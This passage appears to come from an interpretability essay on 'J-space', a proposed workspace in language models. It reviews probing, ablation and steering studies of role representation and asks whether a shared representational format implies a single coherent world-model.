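Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested whether J-space contains that information. They gave three open models sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse, varying the grammar and word order so that neither revealed who had acted on whom. They then trained linear probes to read each person's role from the activations at the end of the sentence. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

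| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Residual stream without J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| J-space | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| Random directions, same number as J-space | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |

The models clearly represented who did what, but J-space contained no more of this information than the same number of random directions. A probe that could detect more complicated patterns did no better.

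The high scores for the whole residual stream apply only to pairs of people the probe was trained on. When Dawlah and colleagues tested the probe on a new pair, it did worse than chance at the end of the sentence and only somewhat better than chance at the person's name. They attribute the failure at the end of the sentence to the way they set up the probes. Until someone finds a probe that works on new pairs, though, the results don't show that these models represent "the one who acts" in one format for doctors, teachers and drivers.

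Roles might still enter J-space. The probes read activations within the sentence, apparently before the model reached the question about roles. In Claude, the number of characters in a line entered J-space only when a question called for it, and roles might do the same. The J-lens also has one direction per word, and no word means "the doctor, as the person giving treatment". Butlin and his co-authors suggest that the true workspace might include separate representations of a dog acting and a dog being acted upon, which the J-lens would miss.

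Dawlah and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens directions at the position of a person's name. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, this reduced accuracy on questions about roles from 99 to 74 percent. Accuracy on questions about which person matched a professional cue had been about as high before the removal and was still 92 percent afterward. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Neither of the other two models showed clear damage specific to roles. J-space may therefore help Gemma-3-27B-IT keep track of who did what, but it is uncertain why only this model showed the effect, because it was both bigger than the other Gemma and the only one of the three trained to follow instructions.

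Their attempts to steer the models are less informative. As a check, they tried to swap "doctor" for "nurse" along J-lens directions, but this changed the relevant probability by less than half a percentage point in every model. Because the edit was too weak to change the person, it can't show much about that person's role. Dawlah and colleagues edited a single layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues swapped countries across a band of layers, which may explain why their results differ.

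The failure probably doesn't mean that J-space exists only in Claude. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports replicating the paper's core claims on the same Qwen model. He finds the evidence for some kind of working memory convincing but considers the J-lens only an approximate way to read it. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), which gives a mathematical account of why the J-lens works, also calls it approximate and limited. In some of the Qwen prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step. That could happen if "France" and "Paris" shared a general direction for Frenchness, because the model wouldn't need to find the country before its capital. Nanda thinks the timing difference in Claude makes this explanation unlikely there.

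### Passing an answer on, or working it out

A process that receives information from a workspace may do little with it. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) distinguishes a process that combines a message with its own information from one that passes on an answer computed elsewhere. To tell the two apart, the researchers built small networks in which one module has information about who holds each object and another has information about where each person is. In one example, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The researchers replace the message about who has the football with one from a different story, in which Bill has it and is in the kitchen. They then query the second module for the football's location.

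| What the module does with the message | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores it | the room |
| Passes on the answer from the other story | the kitchen |
| Learns that Bill has the football and looks up where he is | the hospital |

In the main networks, which had 6.9 million weights, the answer matched "the hospital" in 97 percent of such cases. But of two other networks that differed only in their training data, one passed answers on and the other worked them out. Neither measuring accuracy nor cutting off the channel between the modules distinguished the two.

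Swapping concepts in J-space is better evidence of how other processes use its contents than removing J-space, which shows only that Claude reasons worse without it. If the model answers "6" after "ant" replaces "spider", some later process has presumably supplied the number of legs, since "ant" isn't a number. The country swaps suggest the same for capitals, languages and continents.

In both experiments, however, Claude combined the new content with stored knowledge about ants or China. In He and Wu's example, the second module had to combine the message with a fact about the current situation, where Bill is. A world-model of a story depends on this second kind of combination, because stored knowledge doesn't include where a particular character has left her car. He and Wu's networks had to exchange messages because the researchers had divided the relevant facts between modules, but a pretrained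 language model does not have to divide its knowledge that way.

### Is a shared format a shared world-model?

Even a complete global workspace would guarantee only that many processes can use the same contents. Those contents could still conflict, like two notices on a board that give different times for the same meeting.

Nanda's account of why a shared format develops helps explain how a model could have one without having a single coherent world-model. When a model processes "Michael Jordan", it retrieves information about basketball before it can determine whether the text will need it. Many later processes might use that information, and they might use it in the same way for other players, so it is efficient for all of them to represent basketball along one direction, much as the parts of a well-written program communicate through a standard interface. If only one process produces a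 concept and only one other reads it, the two can use a format that no other process shares. On his account, training favors processes that represent basketball in the same way, but their information about who is winning the game doesn't have to be consistent.

Similar formats can even arise in different networks. According to *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), the J-spaces of language models and vision models approximately match after one is rotated. This similarity does not mean that a language model given a description of a kitchen and a separate vision model given an image of it have a joint model of that kitchen.

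Within one network, J-space provides more than a common vocabulary. One edit can change what Sonnet 4.5 says about a country's capital, language and continent, so all three answers evidently depend on one representation of which country the prompt is about. J-space can also hold results that build on one another. As Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. But each result in that calculation is needed only for the next, whereas the parts of a situation depend on one another in many directions. If the brother crashes the borrowed car, for example, his sister can't drive to work, his insurer may have to pay, and the space outside his house is empty.

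J-space also probably couldn't hold a whole situation. A dozen unrelated people and objects would exceed what it held in the list experiment. Human working memory also has room for only a few items, yet a person experiences a whole kitchen and can glance at any part of it when needed. Similarly, a language model can use attention to read the activations at any earlier position in a story. If the model has one world-model of the story, that world-model is therefore probably spread across many positions and mostly outside J-space, with J-space holding the few parts that the model is reasoning about at the time.

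The existing evidence is equally compatible with that arrangement and with several local models that exchange results through J-space with no check that the results are consistent. Researchers could test this with the borrowed car by swapping the lender and the borrower in a model's activations, then seeing whether its answers about the drive to the station, the insurance and the parking space all changed to match. The experiments on doctors and nurses suggest that researchers would have to make most of that edit outside J-space.
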